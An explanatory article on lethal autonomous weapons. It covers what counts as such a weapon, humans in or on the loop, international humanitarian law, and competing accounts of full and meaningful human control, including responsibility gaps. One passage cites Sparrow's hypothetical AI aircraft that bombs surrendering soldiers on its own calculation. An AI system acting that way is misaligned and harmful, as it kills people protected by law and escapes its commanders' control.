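# Can a lethal autonomous weapon remain fully under human control?

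## Autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, after someone has activated it, can select and engage targets by itself, with no further action from an operator. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS. Some have been in service for decades, such as the radar-guided guns that warships use against incoming missiles. Others are small drones with image-recognition software. Governments, military lawyers and campaigners have argued since about 2012 over how much control people must keep over such weapons, and much of the argument has been about what "control" means.

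### Selecting and engaging

The definition above comes from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs these weapons in the American armed forces. The 2012 version used the term "human operator". The Pentagon dropped "human" in 2023, but the glossary still defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

Selecting a target means picking out a particular object, person or group for attack, and engaging it means using force against it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses the same two functions, which its *Autonomous weapons* calls the "critical functions". Autonomy in other functions does not by itself make something an autonomous weapon. Examples include a drone that steers itself to a map reference and a missile that follows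 a target chosen and locked by an operator. Software that recommends targets to a headquarters also falls outside the definition, because it applies no force.

An autonomous weapon selects a target by comparing sensor readings with a target profile, which describes, in sensor data, what the weapon will treat as a target. The readings may be of heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal. A match triggers the attack. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, because a footstep sets them off and no person chooses the victim, but the Pentagon's directive excludes mines.

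Autonomous weapons trouble people who accept guided missiles because whoever launches one relies on a target profile, which describes a kind of thing to attack, and does not choose the specific object or the exact time and place. According to the ICRC, armed forces have so far mostly kept the consequences small. They typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC also says that armed forces are expanding the kinds of targets they attack with these weapons and the situations in which they use them.

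Government experts who meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular arms, have worked towards their own definition of autonomous weapons. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) uses the verbs "identify, select, and engage". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts that delegations argued over "identify" the year it was added. The word mattered because each extra function that a weapon must perform unaided makes the class of autonomous weapons smaller. The experts still count a weapon as autonomous if a person has set the parameters of its targets. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained at the group's September 2026 session that a system is still autonomous if an operator names a category of targets and the system works out which members of it to attack.

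### One attack, from detection to impact

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. A commander who wants to destroy an enemy's air-defence radars might decide to use one and set the limits for the attack. The operator then loads a profile of that type of radar's signal, marks out a search area, sets a time after which the munition must stop searching, and launches it.

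The receiver picks up a transmission over the search area (detection), and the software matches the signal to the profile (identification). If two or three radars are transmitting, the software ranks them. It then chooses one (selection) and times the attack. The weapon dives, using the radar's signal to steer (terminal guidance), and the warhead explodes.

People can influence this attack at several points. They settle almost everything before launch: whether to attack at all, with what target profile, where, and for how long. Every weapon allows for these decisions. Once the software has found a match, an operator could review it and approve or refuse the attack, provided that the designers built in a pause and a radio link carries the picture back. During the dive, the operator could still call off the attack if the link holds and a few seconds remain. An enemy could prevent both approval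 and recall by jamming the radio. After the explosion, people can only investigate and change what they do next time.

According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the Israeli Harpy has detected, attacked and destroyed radar emitters since the early 1990s, and has arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon all along.

### In, on and out of the loop

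In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, in which Bonnie Docherty classified weapons by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting in any attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no person approves an attack or can stop one after the weapon is activated.

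The Pentagon classifies weapons differently, by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though it may acquire, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. This category includes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

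Semi-autonomous weapons roughly match "in the loop," operator-supervised weapons roughly match "on the loop," and autonomous weapons with no supervisor match "out of the loop." The Pentagon uses "autonomous" for both supervised and unsupervised weapons, so a weapon that an American official calls autonomous may still have an operator who can stop it.

Having a human in the loop is even less of a guarantee of control with fire-and-forget missiles, which the US Department of Defense counts as semi-autonomous. The operator selects a target and launches the missile, but its seeker may switch on only later, in flight, and home in on what it finds. The department relies on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker finds the right target. The operator approved that target, but after launch may have no more power over the missile than over a bullet.

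Target groups raise a different difficulty. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group but a model of tank does not, so the Pentagon draws its line close to where the Geneva chair did. Just Security tests that line with a swarm of drones that a brigade sends against a formation its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the operator selected. The directive does not resolve this, and the same drones might count as semi-autonomous at launch but not on arrival.

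A weapon may also be able to do more than its owners let it do. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do, and a semi-autonomous one by what it is *intended* to do. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can recognise and track targets by itself, and the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target, which would put the human in the loop. The same aircraft can be operated either way, depending on its settings and orders.

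This makes battlefield reports hard to judge. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that engaged retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts considered this the first use of a fully autonomous weapon against people, but the manufacturer disputed that. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian munition, the V2U, that can reportedly select and engage targets without an operator. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that Ukrainian drones without human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. Nobody has yet proved that account. Wreckage can show what software a drone carried, but not necessarily whether anyone had switched it on.

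### What the law asks, and of whom

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three basic duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means taking constant care to verify the target, choose the means and timing least harmful to civilians, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

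These duties fall on people. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions explicitly addresses some of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC adds a more general reason. States and armed groups are abstractions and can obey the law only through what people decide and do. Those people are then accountable for their decisions and actions, since a court cannot try a munition.

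The duties also require judgement that a target profile does not contain. A soldier who throws down a rifle and surrenders is protected from that moment, but still gives off the same heat and has much the same outline. A farmhouse becomes a military objective when troops fire from it, and may stop being one when they leave. Proportionality requires someone to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, and that balance changes during the battle.

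The person who fires an ordinary weapon makes these judgements about a known target at a known time, but the user of an autonomous weapon must make them at activation, before knowing exactly when, where or what it will strike. The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, throughout its area of operation and for as long as it is active, and that they can do so only if they tightly restrict its use. The ICRC is campaigning for a treaty, and this conclusion is its own, but the premise that human judgement is essential to lawful use has much wider support. The Geneva experts, who work by consensus and include the main military powers, affirmed it in 2019.

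### How human control became the issue

*Losing Humanity* called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems is First in the World* (2013) records that the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. The directive required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, call this arguably the first official reference to human control, although the Americans had avoided the word "control". The phrase that caught on came from Article 36, a British group named after the treaty article on the legal review of new weapons. In a 2013 paper on British policy, it asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual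 attacks". Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), shows that even this paper used the phrase in two ways, on one page for something states should ensure in each attack and on the next as a test for weapons that states should not develop.

Diplomats quickly took up the demand for human control. Campaigners launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and that November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states parties to the CCW agreed to hold expert talks the following May. "Meaningful human control" was already an established term at those talks, which grew into the Group of Governmental Experts whose drafts define these weapons. American delegates objected to the word "control". They argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever strikes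 the machine recommends has control over the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement, whereas automation can carry out a judgement that people made earlier. The dispute has continued through several rounds of drafting. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the CCW's member states failed to agree on treaty negotiations and gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument, while the ICRC repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

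The American objection exposes a real ambiguity. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, which concerns how far the weapon depends on a person, such as whether an operator can override it, from indirect control, which concerns how far people can trust the weapon to perform as they expect. A government can improve either one without changing the other.

"Human control" of a weapon can mean that a person approves each target, that a person watches the attack and can stop it, or only that people set the target profile, area and duration before launch. A person approves the target of a fire-and-forget missile but may be unable to stop it after launch. A warship's defensive gun in automatic mode has a supervisor, but nobody approves each burst. A radar-hunting munition with no radio link has neither target approval nor supervision, but it may still stay within the limits its commander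 set. In a stricter sense, human control means that the operators know what the weapon is about to do, can change or stop it in time, and can be sure that nobody else can. Can a weapon that selects its own targets ever be under human control in that sense?

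## What full control of a weapon would require

A weapon is under full human control, in the strict sense, only while six conditions hold: observation, prediction, timely command, compliance, exclusivity and persistence. This list appears in no treaty or military manual, but is one way of ordering requirements that lawyers, engineers and campaigners have put forward separately. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely action with the ability to intervene, and accountability. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so. Horowitz and Scharre note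 in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) that the Pentagon's directive adds protection against tampering and cyber-attack. Persistence is included because of concern about weapons that change after their makers have tested them.

### The six conditions

Each condition can fail while the other five hold.

Observation means that the operator can learn what the weapon is doing and what it is about to attack. Suppose a munition can receive radio orders but cannot send anything back. It hunts over a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships, so the operator can foresee the result well enough to launch it, and it will turn away on command. But the operator does not know which ship it has picked or when to call it off. A live feed does not always solve the problem. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier in a tank aiming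 at a building when the data feed shows people walking in front of it. The enemy has swapped in a false feed to prevent the shot, and by coincidence people really are there. The soldier's belief is true, but it would have been the same if the street had been empty. Devitt rules out such luck with a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, under which someone who knows a thing would not believe it if it were false. An operator's beliefs about the target ought to pass the same test.

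Prediction means that the operator can foresee the weapon's effects well enough to judge whether to use it. Suppose a drone hunts lorries along a road whose traffic nobody has surveyed. The operator sees each lorry, has a minute to refuse each attack, and can rely on the drone to carry out the order. At launch, though, the operator does not know whether the drone will find an ammunition convoy or a delivery of food aid. According to the ICRC, even an operator who can stop every attack needs some knowledge of what a weapon will do next in order to judge when and how to intervene.

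Command is timely if the operator can form and send an order, and the weapon can carry it out, before the harm occurs. A munition 300 metres from its target and diving at 60 metres a second will hit in five seconds. If the operator needs three seconds to notice a bus and decide to abort, the radio link takes one, and the munition takes two to pull out of the dive, the order comes a second too late even if nothing fails. Roff and Moyes write that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the possible harm. They would accept intervention by another system where people are too slow, and an automatic cut-out might save the bus, but that would not be a command from the operator.

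Compliance means that the weapon does what its operator orders, including stopping. A designer could program a munition to ignore all further orders once its seeker has locked on, so that an enemy cannot call it off with a forged signal. If the operator then sees that it has locked on to the wrong vehicle and sends a recall ten seconds before impact, the munition will fly on, although it has time to turn away. It fails to comply even though it is working as designed and the operator knew about the rule.

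Exclusivity means that only authorised people can command or alter the weapon. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe software with hidden instructions that run only on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals. They consider weapons especially vulnerable to sabotage if they have no manual mode and many of their components come from one foreign company. An operator lacks full control of a drone if its supplier has kept a secret password to the controls. The supplier may never use the password, and the drone may do everything the operator wants, but the supplier could take over at any moment.

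Persistence means that the other five conditions stay true through updates, learning, damage and time. A drone may meet all five on Monday and receive new target-recognition software on Friday that nobody has tested against the local vehicles. Even on Monday it lacked persistence, because nothing ensured that Monday's test results would still hold after the update. The ICRC warns that a remote-controlled weapon could become an autonomous one "with just a software upgrade".

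In battle, the conditions for full control tend to fail together. Jamming that blocks the information an operator receives from a weapon will usually block the operator's orders too, and a hacker who gets into the weapon may change both how it behaves and the data it sends back.

### Controllable and observable systems

Control engineers have exact definitions of controllability and observability, two concepts that the Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced around 1960. Both concern a system's state, meaning the numbers that describe it at a given moment, such as position and speed. A system is controllable if its inputs can steer it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if someone who knows its inputs and outputs can work out its state.

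For a linear system there is a simple test. Write the system as

ẋ = Ax + Bu

where x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, u is the input, A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input acts on it. If the state has n variables, put the columns B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side. The system is controllable exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of independent columns, is n.

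Take two variables, with A = diag(0, 1) and B = (1, 0). The equations are then

ẋ₁ = u  and  ẋ₂ = x₂.

The product AB is (0, 0), so the controllability matrix has only one nonzero column. Its rank is therefore 1, but controllability requires rank 2. The input can bring the first variable to any value but has no effect on the second. Unless x₂ starts at zero, it grows as eᵗ, doubling about every 0.7 units of time, whatever the operator does.

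The operator may nevertheless see all of this. If a sensor reports the sum x₁ + x₂, then C = (1, 1) describes the sensor and CA = (0, 1). These two rows are independent, so the system passes the matching test for observability. The operator can therefore work out both variables and watch the second one grow without bound.

Controllability concerns what an input could do, whether or not anyone is using it or using it well. In this sense, a car is as controllable with a sleeping driver as with an alert one. Similarly, a working recall button shows only that somebody could stop an attack.

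The answer also depends on the equations. If the lower-left entry of A changes from 0 to 1, then ẋ₂ = x₁ + x₂, AB = (0, 1), and the rank is 2. The input, which had no effect on x₂ before, can now steer it through x₁. Changing the entry back removes that control, even though the motor and the sensor stay the same. In a weapon, software sets much of A, so whoever can rewrite the software can give or take away control.

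Weapons only partly fit this model, because the rank test assumes that somebody knows the equations, that they include everything that matters, and that the input can be as strong as necessary. Some software comes close to meeting these assumptions. Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but he accepts that an unchanging program that plays tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable", since a programmer can verify its source code. That program only has to deal with a nine-square board. The code of a radar-hunting munition may be almost as simple, but its equations leave out the weather, the enemy and any civilians who have just parked beside the radar.

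Engineers also want to be able to move a system from any state to any other, which is more than an operator needs. An operator mostly needs a way to get the weapon out of any state in which it is about to do unwanted harm. Englert and colleagues rank the means of control that people may have over a machine, from an on/off switch, through changing its parameters or objectives, to reprogramming it completely. An off switch may be enough for a gun on a ship, but it is less useful on an aircraft, which, as the ICRC observes, cannot stop in mid-air.

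The biggest difficulty is that an autonomous weapon is itself a controller. In the equations, the input u acts directly on the state. An operator's order goes to software that uses it as data, along with sensor readings, to calculate what to do. Yampolskiy quotes the control engineer Edwin Chong, who described the AI control problem as "one of controlling controllers" and thought it not so different in principle from textbook problems. Chong may be right where engineers know the inner controller's rules and those rules don't change. But Kálmán's test does not cover software that discards orders or an outsider who takes over the input, so compliance and exclusivity have to be separate conditions.

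### Reliability, predictability, judgement and responsibility

Reliability measures how often a weapon fails, and a weapon can be very reliable without being under anyone's control. The ICRC's example is the anti-personnel landmine. A good mine goes off every time something heavy enough presses on it, and its user knows exactly how it works, so it is reliable and, in a narrow sense, predictable. In a broad sense it is highly unpredictable, because nobody knows who will step on it or when. Similarly, a radar-hunting munition in autonomous mode may attack only radars that emit one type of signal and never miss, but its user cannot tell whether civilians will be near the radar it hits. The condition of prediction requires predictability in the broad sense, which depends on the place as much as on the weapon, since a weapon that behaves predictably at sea may not do so in a town.

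Even perfect prediction falls short of control. An astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second and can do nothing about it.

Human judgement is different from full control. The button-pressing operator in the American objection, from the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), could meet all six conditions for full control and exercise no judgement. A commander who deliberates for a week and then fires a missile that nobody can recall has exercised judgement without having full control. Full control is a capacity, and judgement is part of using it well, since someone with full control of a drone can still order it to bomb a hospital. Governments have not agreed on which of the two the law should require. In 2025 the Geneva experts' draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching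 Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom were among those in favour, while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it.

Roff and Moyes include accountability among the elements of human control, partly because people who expect to face consequences take more care. Accountability is not one of the six conditions, because a court martial can punish a commander only after an attack, when it is too late to stop it. A person can also be responsible for a weapon they no longer control. A soldier who lays a mine, for example, cannot stop it from exploding later but can still be to blame for laying it. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes a way for people to take responsibility for autonomous weapons in advance, but treats responsibility separately from the question of control, which it leaves open.

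### Arrows, shells, mines and drones

The table applies the six conditions to five weapons after they have left their user's hands, which for the drone means after take-off. "Persistence" here means whether the conditions that hold at release still hold afterwards.

| Weapon | Observation | Prediction | Timely command | Compliance | Exclusivity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | Yes, by eye | Good, apart from gusts | No | Takes no orders | Yes | Yes, for a few seconds |
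| Artillery shell | Only with a spotter | Good | No | Takes no orders | Yes | Yes, for the flight |
| Landmine | No | Poor | No | Takes no orders | No, anyone can dig it up | No, it may stay live for years |
| Remotely piloted drone | Yes, while the link holds | Good | Yes, until it fires | Yes, barring faults | Depends on the security of the link | Depends on upkeep |
| Self-correcting arrow | Yes, by eye | Very good | No | Takes no new orders | Yes | Yes, for a few seconds |

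Devitt compares an expert archer, who senses the wind and shoots during a lull, with a novice who shoots rashly and so "lacks full control". This comparison places control before the release, though it is a reasonable way to talk about archers. The expert predicts the arrow's flight better than the novice, but neither can alter its flight once it is in the air.

Like an archer, an artillery crew cannot change a shot after firing it, and a shell takes longer to land than an arrow. If a spotter sees a child run towards the point of impact while the shell is in flight, the spotter can see exactly what is happening but cannot stop or redirect the shell, just as the operator can watch x₂ grow but cannot control it.

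The remotely piloted drone comes closest to full control because a person selects every target, but this also means it is not autonomous. It depends on a radio link for nearly everything. Control over any missile it fires must be assessed separately. Horowitz and Scharre note that only modern, advanced weapons have allowed commanders to redirect or abort a projectile in flight.

Devitt imagines a self-correcting arrow, with stabilisers that return it to the path its archer programmed whenever the wind pushes it off. In Devitt's view no human controls this arrow in flight, but it does what a human intended, much as a cruise missile keeps to a target a person selected. The stabilisers make the arrow's flight more predictable but give the archer no more command over it. Devitt then imagines a projectile that could abort its attack on a building if a child walked in. This might well save the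 child, but the archer still could not stop the shot for a reason the programmer had not thought of.

A 2018 guest post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog, which does not represent the organisation's position, argues instead that the software running an autonomous weapon is itself a means of human control, because people write it. On this view, the choice is between a human decision made at the time of the attack and one made earlier and encoded in the software. This usefully corrects the idea that machines take decisions away from people. But the programmer who encoded the decision is rarely the operator who must answer for the attack, and the argument holds only, in the post's words, "barring malfunctions". Good code can provide prediction and compliance, but the operator cannot learn from it what the weapon is about to hit, and can intervene only if somebody has built in a means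 of doing so.

### Is the standard too strict?

Hardly any weapon has been under full control after release. Horowitz and Scharre made this objection to a standard proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who favour a ban. The committee wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", enough time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be called back. The committee's rule would arguably outlaw weapons as old as the sling. It would also miss what is new about autonomy, because it demands a kind of control that older weapons never allowed either. Horowitz and Scharre consider even fire-and-forget missiles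 to be under effective control, provided that trained operators understand how the missiles work and what their limits are.

This is a strong argument against writing full control into law, since a treaty requiring that every weapon be recallable would ban most artillery. It is a weaker argument against using full control as a standard for comparing weapons, because the shell and the autonomous weapon fall short of it in different ways.

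When a gun crew fires a shell, they have already decided what it will hit, where and roughly when. Only the circumstances within the blast area can change during the flight. When an autonomous weapon is launched, its target and the place and time of the strike are still undecided, because the environment triggers the strike, as Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. On their reading of the law, the attack begins at activation, because from that moment the weapon endangers every person and object in the area that fits its target profile.

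Suppose a shell is dangerous within 100 metres of its point of impact and flies for 40 seconds. Its crew must be confident about what is in roughly three hectares for that time. If a munition searches a square of ten kilometres by ten for two hours, its commander must consider about 3,000 times the area for 180 times as long, because the commander cannot know where in the square its single strike will land.

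Some of those who resist strict standards of control recognise this difference. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) has a separate category for weapons that engage specific targets "that the commander or operator did not know of" at activation. Scharre and Kelley Sayler wrote about weapons that would be free to select their own targets over a wide area once launched, in a brief for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The CNAS (2016) summary of the brief acknowledges that this raises new legal, ethical and safety questions. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* explains why the difference might matter morally: human control requires a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon eventually does in a specific attack.

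The reply to Horowitz and Scharre succeeds, but it establishes only a difference of degree, and autonomous weapons do not always leave more to chance. A radar-hunting munition that searches a small patch of open sea for five minutes may leave less to chance than a cruise missile that flies two hours to a fixed address in a city, because a building that was empty at launch may be full when the missile arrives.

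## Meaningful human control as a lesser standard

Most people who want a rule on autonomous weapons ask only for "meaningful" human control, because a rule that demanded all six conditions for full control would ban artillery shells as well as drones. Some of them think that even a weapon nobody can recall can meet this lesser standard. According to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), the phrase refers to control over the selection and engagement of targets, including when, where and how people use a weapon, against whom, and with what effects. This definition does not settle how much control is enough.

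Advocates deliberately left open what counts as "meaningful" control. Roff and Moyes start from two premises that they expect most people to accept. A machine should not apply force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts, without understanding why, is not really in control. They use the word "meaningful" mainly to signal that governments still have to agree on what lies between these extremes, and they expect the final line to be a political choice. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, see some use in this ambiguity, since governments that cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is can still discuss what people should do. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, wants countries to adopt the standard but calls it useless, and potentially harmful, until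 somebody works out what it means in practice.

### Control before, during and after an attack

Roff and Moyes spread control over three periods. Before a war, people design, buy and test weapons and train the users. During the war, a commander matches a weapon to a particular place and time. Afterwards, courts and superior officers hold people to account. Good design cannot replace the commander's decision, because the designers do not know where the weapon will be used.

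Their most demanding claim is that a person must judge each attack separately, at the tactical level. They infer this from the treaty rule that requires precautions from those who plan or decide upon an attack. A general's approval of a whole campaign would not be enough, and a weapon could not move from one attack to the next until a person ordered it to. Otherwise, they argue, armed forces could let a single decision cover larger areas and longer periods, until the commander knew almost nothing about what the weapon would hit.

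The law does not say where one attack ends and another begins. Suppose a drone carries four bombs and destroys four radars, 20 kilometres apart, in one afternoon. It needs four orders if each strike is a separate attack, but only one if they all count as a single attack. Roff and Moyes admit that the boundary is unsettled and want the requirement of human control to stop armed forces from stretching it. But they define the requirement in terms of attacks, so it can do little to prevent this until governments agree on what counts as a single attack.

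Horowitz and Scharre start from what armed forces already do. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, may have only seconds to decide, and leaves the steering to the missile. Unlike someone who presses a button by reflex, though, the pilot uses the sensor data, along with knowledge of the missile and the situation, to judge whether the shot is lawful. From cases like this they derive three components of meaningful control:

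- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon, and its users have the training to control it effectively.

Meaningful human control does not require any one person to know everything about an attack. A pilot may rely on a controller on the ground who chose the target, and each is responsible for their own part.

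The main attraction of this account is that an army could adopt it immediately, but it gives less guidance on the weapons in dispute. The pilot knows which aircraft the missile is meant for, whereas someone who launches a loitering munition has to know "enough" about targets that nobody has found yet. Horowitz and Scharre also leave open whether their standard adds anything to the law. They describe one school that treats meaningful control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can obey existing rules, and another that treats it as an additional rule, under which a weapon could be illegal even if its users complied with all the others.

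### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most detailed philosophical account, which draws on the debate about free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia of open spaces stops them from crossing the street to help a stranger does not respond to reasons in the right way. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but the process is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

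The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Like Nozick's test for knowledge, it depends on how the system would have behaved if the facts had been different. For example, an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies got every new picture right, but it relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

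The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. This understanding can come before the harm. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is responsible for having decided to drink.

Now suppose a loitering munition searches for army lorries behind the front, using a target profile of a heat signature and an outline. The enemy's medical corps has converted one of these lorries into an ambulance and put a red cross on the roof, but the munition's infrared camera cannot make out the cross. The munition matches the ambulance to the profile and destroys it.

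The munition taken alone fails the tracking condition. Its commander had a reason to destroy supply lorries and a reason to spare medical vehicles, which the law protects, but the munition attacked the ambulance just as it would have attacked a vehicle carrying ammunition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, however, apply the condition to the whole system, including the people and procedures around the machine, and they allow people to meet it by arranging the environment. Their civilian example is a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists and therefore gets its own lane. Similarly, the commander could confine the munition to a road that ambulances do not use. If an ambulance took a wrong turning and was attacked there, that one failure would not prove that the system lacked meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for a reasonable threshold of reliability but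 give no figure, so two lawyers who accept their theory could still disagree about whether this strike was under meaningful human control.

The tracing condition depends on who knew what:

- The commander knows that the profile covers ambulances and launches anyway, to gain an advantage. Someone understood the weapon and was answerable for it, so tracing holds. On their account tracking holds as well, because the munition serves the commander's reasons, bad as they are. This is a deliberate war crime under meaningful human control.
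- The programmers know that the software cannot see red crosses but assume that the commander will allow for it. The commander accepts responsibility for the strike but, after poor training, believes that the software recognises medical vehicles. Nobody combines the knowledge with the responsibility, so tracing fails, although no one meant any harm.
- The commander knows the limits of the software, checks which roads the medical corps uses, and is unlucky. Tracing holds, and any blame depends on how careful the checks were.

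None of this depends on whether the munition had a radio link, so a weapon can meet both conditions even if its operator can neither observe nor recall it. In principle, an operator could also have full control of a drone while tracing fails, because everyone involved, including the operator, regards the consequences as somebody else's responsibility. Meaningful control in this sense is easier to achieve than full control, but it also requires someone involved to accept responsibility for the consequences, which full control does not.

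### Three roles for the human

Amoroso and Tamburrini would judge the careful but unlucky commander differently. They draw three roles for the person from the main objections to autonomous weapons. Image-recognition software sometimes makes bizarre mistakes that any soldier would notice, so a person should be a "fail-safe actor" who prevents unlawful attacks. Criminal courts can usually convict only someone who acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness, so a person should be an "accountability attractor", placed so that responsibility falls on them. They also hold that human dignity requires a moral agent to make any decision that affects people's lives, bodies or property, and they call the person who makes it a "moral agency enactor".

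Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think one level of control suits every weapon. The Dutch government has argued that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini find this too permissive where civilians are present and targets turn up unexpectedly. Requiring a person to approve every shot, however, would be too restrictive for a gun that defends a base against incoming rockets. They therefore distinguish five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and would accept the first four in different settings but never the fifth.

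| Level | Who does what | Where it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, by default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere, by default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Against targets that planners have already located, or where a person confirms that there are no civilians |
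| 4 | Software selects and attacks while a person can override it | In defence of occupied sites and vehicles |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere |

States would have to agree internationally on every exception to the first two levels. Features that make a weapon harder to predict, such as loitering, swarming and learned decision-making, are reasons to apply the stricter levels. A munition that hunts lorries by itself is at level 5, so its commander lacks meaningful control no matter how well they understand it or how carefully they check the roads.

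Whether that is right depends a good deal on dignity, since a careful commander who sets narrow limits may prevent some mistakes and can certainly be held to account. Even opponents of these weapons disagree about the argument from dignity. The philosopher Robert Sparrow concedes in *Robots and respect* that the argument's strongest form requires us to think of the robot itself as doing the killing. If the weapon is only a commander's means of killing, what counts as respect for the enemy is largely a matter of convention. Sparrow thinks this is still enough to justify a prohibition.

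### The responsibility gap

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The best-known argument that autonomous weapons would create one is in *Killer Robots*, where Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is unclear whom a court should try for the aircraft's attack.

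Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe our enemies, at the least, someone who answers for the decision to kill them, and that nobody could prosecute war crimes without such a person. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents and nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. Some critics accept his premise, including Champagne and Tonkens, who agree in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that someone must be responsible for every action in a military conflict.

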